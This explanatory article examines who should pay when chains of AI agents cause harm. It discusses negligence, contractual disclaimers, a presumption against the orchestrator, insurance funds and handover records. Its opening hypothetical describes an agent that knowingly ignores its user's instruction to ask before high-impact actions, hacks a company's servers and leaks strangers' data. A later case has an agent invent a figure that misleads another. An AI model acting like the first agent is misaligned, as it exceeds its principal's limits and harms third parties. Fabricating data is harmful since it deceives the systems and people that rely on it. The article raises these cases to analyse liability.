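The group tested this view on an imaginary case in which Alice tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The agent needs her details, but the company that stores them is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers and accidentally publishes strangers' data. Alice had told it to ask before taking any high-impact action. According to its written reasoning, the agent recognised that the hack was such an action, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

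The group accepted that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, the strangers could then get nothing. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, would compensate them, but some members worried about treating companies that had invested in safety the same as those that hadn't. The article in The Business Times goes further and claims that the incentive to test properly would disappear. That overstates the problem, because a company that tests its agents should have fewer accidents to pay for, even if it pays just as much for each one.

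### Contracts that pass liability on

Companies can also decide among themselves who will pay. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can't normally stop the coach passengers from suing the developer, because the passengers never agreed to them. But the terms may let the developer recover what it pays them from the customer.

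In a chain of agents, the people affected may not have read the terms. Under a law that nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract without a person reviewing it. X's agent could therefore accept Y's terms in the middle of a task and take on Y's liability without anyone at X noticing. X could prevent this by giving its agent a list of terms it is not allowed to accept.

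IMDA's working group feared that if every company disclaimed responsibility, the user would bear all the risk. Singapore already restricts some disclaimers. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would make developers' terms unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably restricted liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

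### Presuming the orchestrator's developer responsible

Srinivasan suggests that legislators consider three ways to divide liability between developers whose agents combined without human approval: joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would help the passengers, who would only have to identify X. It would also give X a reason to vet the agents it hires.

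The effect on safety depends on who ultimately pays for the harm. Suppose wrong bridge heights cause $300,000 of harm a year. X could check every bridge against another source for $100,000 a year, while Z could add the clearance above each lane for $10,000. If X has to pay for all accidents and can't recover any of the money, it will buy the expensive check, and Z will have no reason to improve its data. If X can recover the money from Z, or refuse to use Z until it improves its data, Z is more likely to make the cheaper fix.

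A hired agent may also mislead an orchestrator that works properly. Suppose X's agent gave the correct height, checked Y's credentials and asked Y's agent to confirm the clearance, but Z's agent had invented the clearance figure. X could then rebut the presumption, which seems fair to X. But the passengers would have to seek compensation from Y and Z, either of which might be bankrupt or on another continent.

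IMDA's group discussed an arrangement that handles this case better. One company, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the events, would compensate the victims first and then recover what it could from the others. The passengers wouldn't have to wait while X used its evidence that Z's agent had lied to pursue a claim against Z. X would still lose out if Z couldn't pay, but unlike the passengers, X could have chosen to hire only insured agents.

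This could still discourage small companies from building orchestrators, or lead them to use only a few large suppliers. The group considered capping the amount or limiting liability to harm one or two steps away. A limit based on steps would need careful drafting, because a company could reduce its liability by adding an intermediary.

The orchestrator's developer may also be the wrong party to hold responsible. IMDA's paper distinguishes the company that provides orchestration software from the company that operates it, which sets the permissions and can pause the work. If a customer downloads free software and gives it unlimited access to a bank account, the software's developer has little control over the result. It would make more sense to presume that the operator is responsible, unless the harm came from the software's design.

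Such a presumption would not help with A, B and C, because that group has no orchestrator. The fire service, the city and the utility could instead agree beforehand on who pays victims first and how to share the cost. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at an October event for congressional staff discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the rules for American nuclear plants. Those plants must carry their own insurance and pay into a common fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The three organisations could set up a similar fund for the evacuation road.

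### What a handover record must contain

All of these rules work better when somebody can reconstruct what happened. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record each time one agent hands work to another, stating which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. For the coach, that would preserve the figures of 3.7 and 4.0 metres, but it might not show that they measured the wrong things. A more useful record would contain the following:

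| Entry | What it would show after the coach crash |
|---|---|
| Each agent's developer, operator and software version | X's agent hired Y's, which asked Z's |
| The exact request and reply, with units and definitions | 3.7 metres excluded the roof box, and 4.0 metres applied only to the centre of the arch |
| The source and age of the data | Where Z got its figure |
| The authority passed on, and its limits | Whether Y's agent had permission to involve another company |
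| Checks, warnings and refusals | Y's agent added 0.2 metres and questioned neither figure |
| Any human approval, and what the person saw | The tour manager approved a map with no heights on it |

The last entry would also help keep people from becoming moral crumple zones. If the record showed that the fire officer had eight seconds and one line of text, it would be harder to blame the officer for missing the queue of cars.

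Each company could keep its own records, but the records would need a common case number so that investigators could match them. Both sides of a handover should sign the messages and keep copies, so that neither can change its account later. Some of the technology exists. Srinivasan mentions OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that has published standard ways to record what agents do and which tools they use.

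An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping but isn't reliable proof of why it acted. IMDA's paper warns that such explanations may not match the process that produced the decision. Records of the agent's instructions, data and actions are stronger evidence because investigators can check them against other companies' copies.

Companies will be reluctant to share records that contain customers' details or trade secrets. An independent body could hold these records and release only the parts relevant to a claim. A company might also prefer to keep no records. IMDA's group suggested record-keeping requirements or presumptions to help victims prove their claims. For example, courts could presume that a missing record would have counted against the company that should have kept it.

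For a vote on the power line, the record should also contain the voting rule, each system's vote and the data it had at the time. A missing vote needs its own entry, because otherwise nobody could tell whether B's software had abstained, failed, or never received the question.
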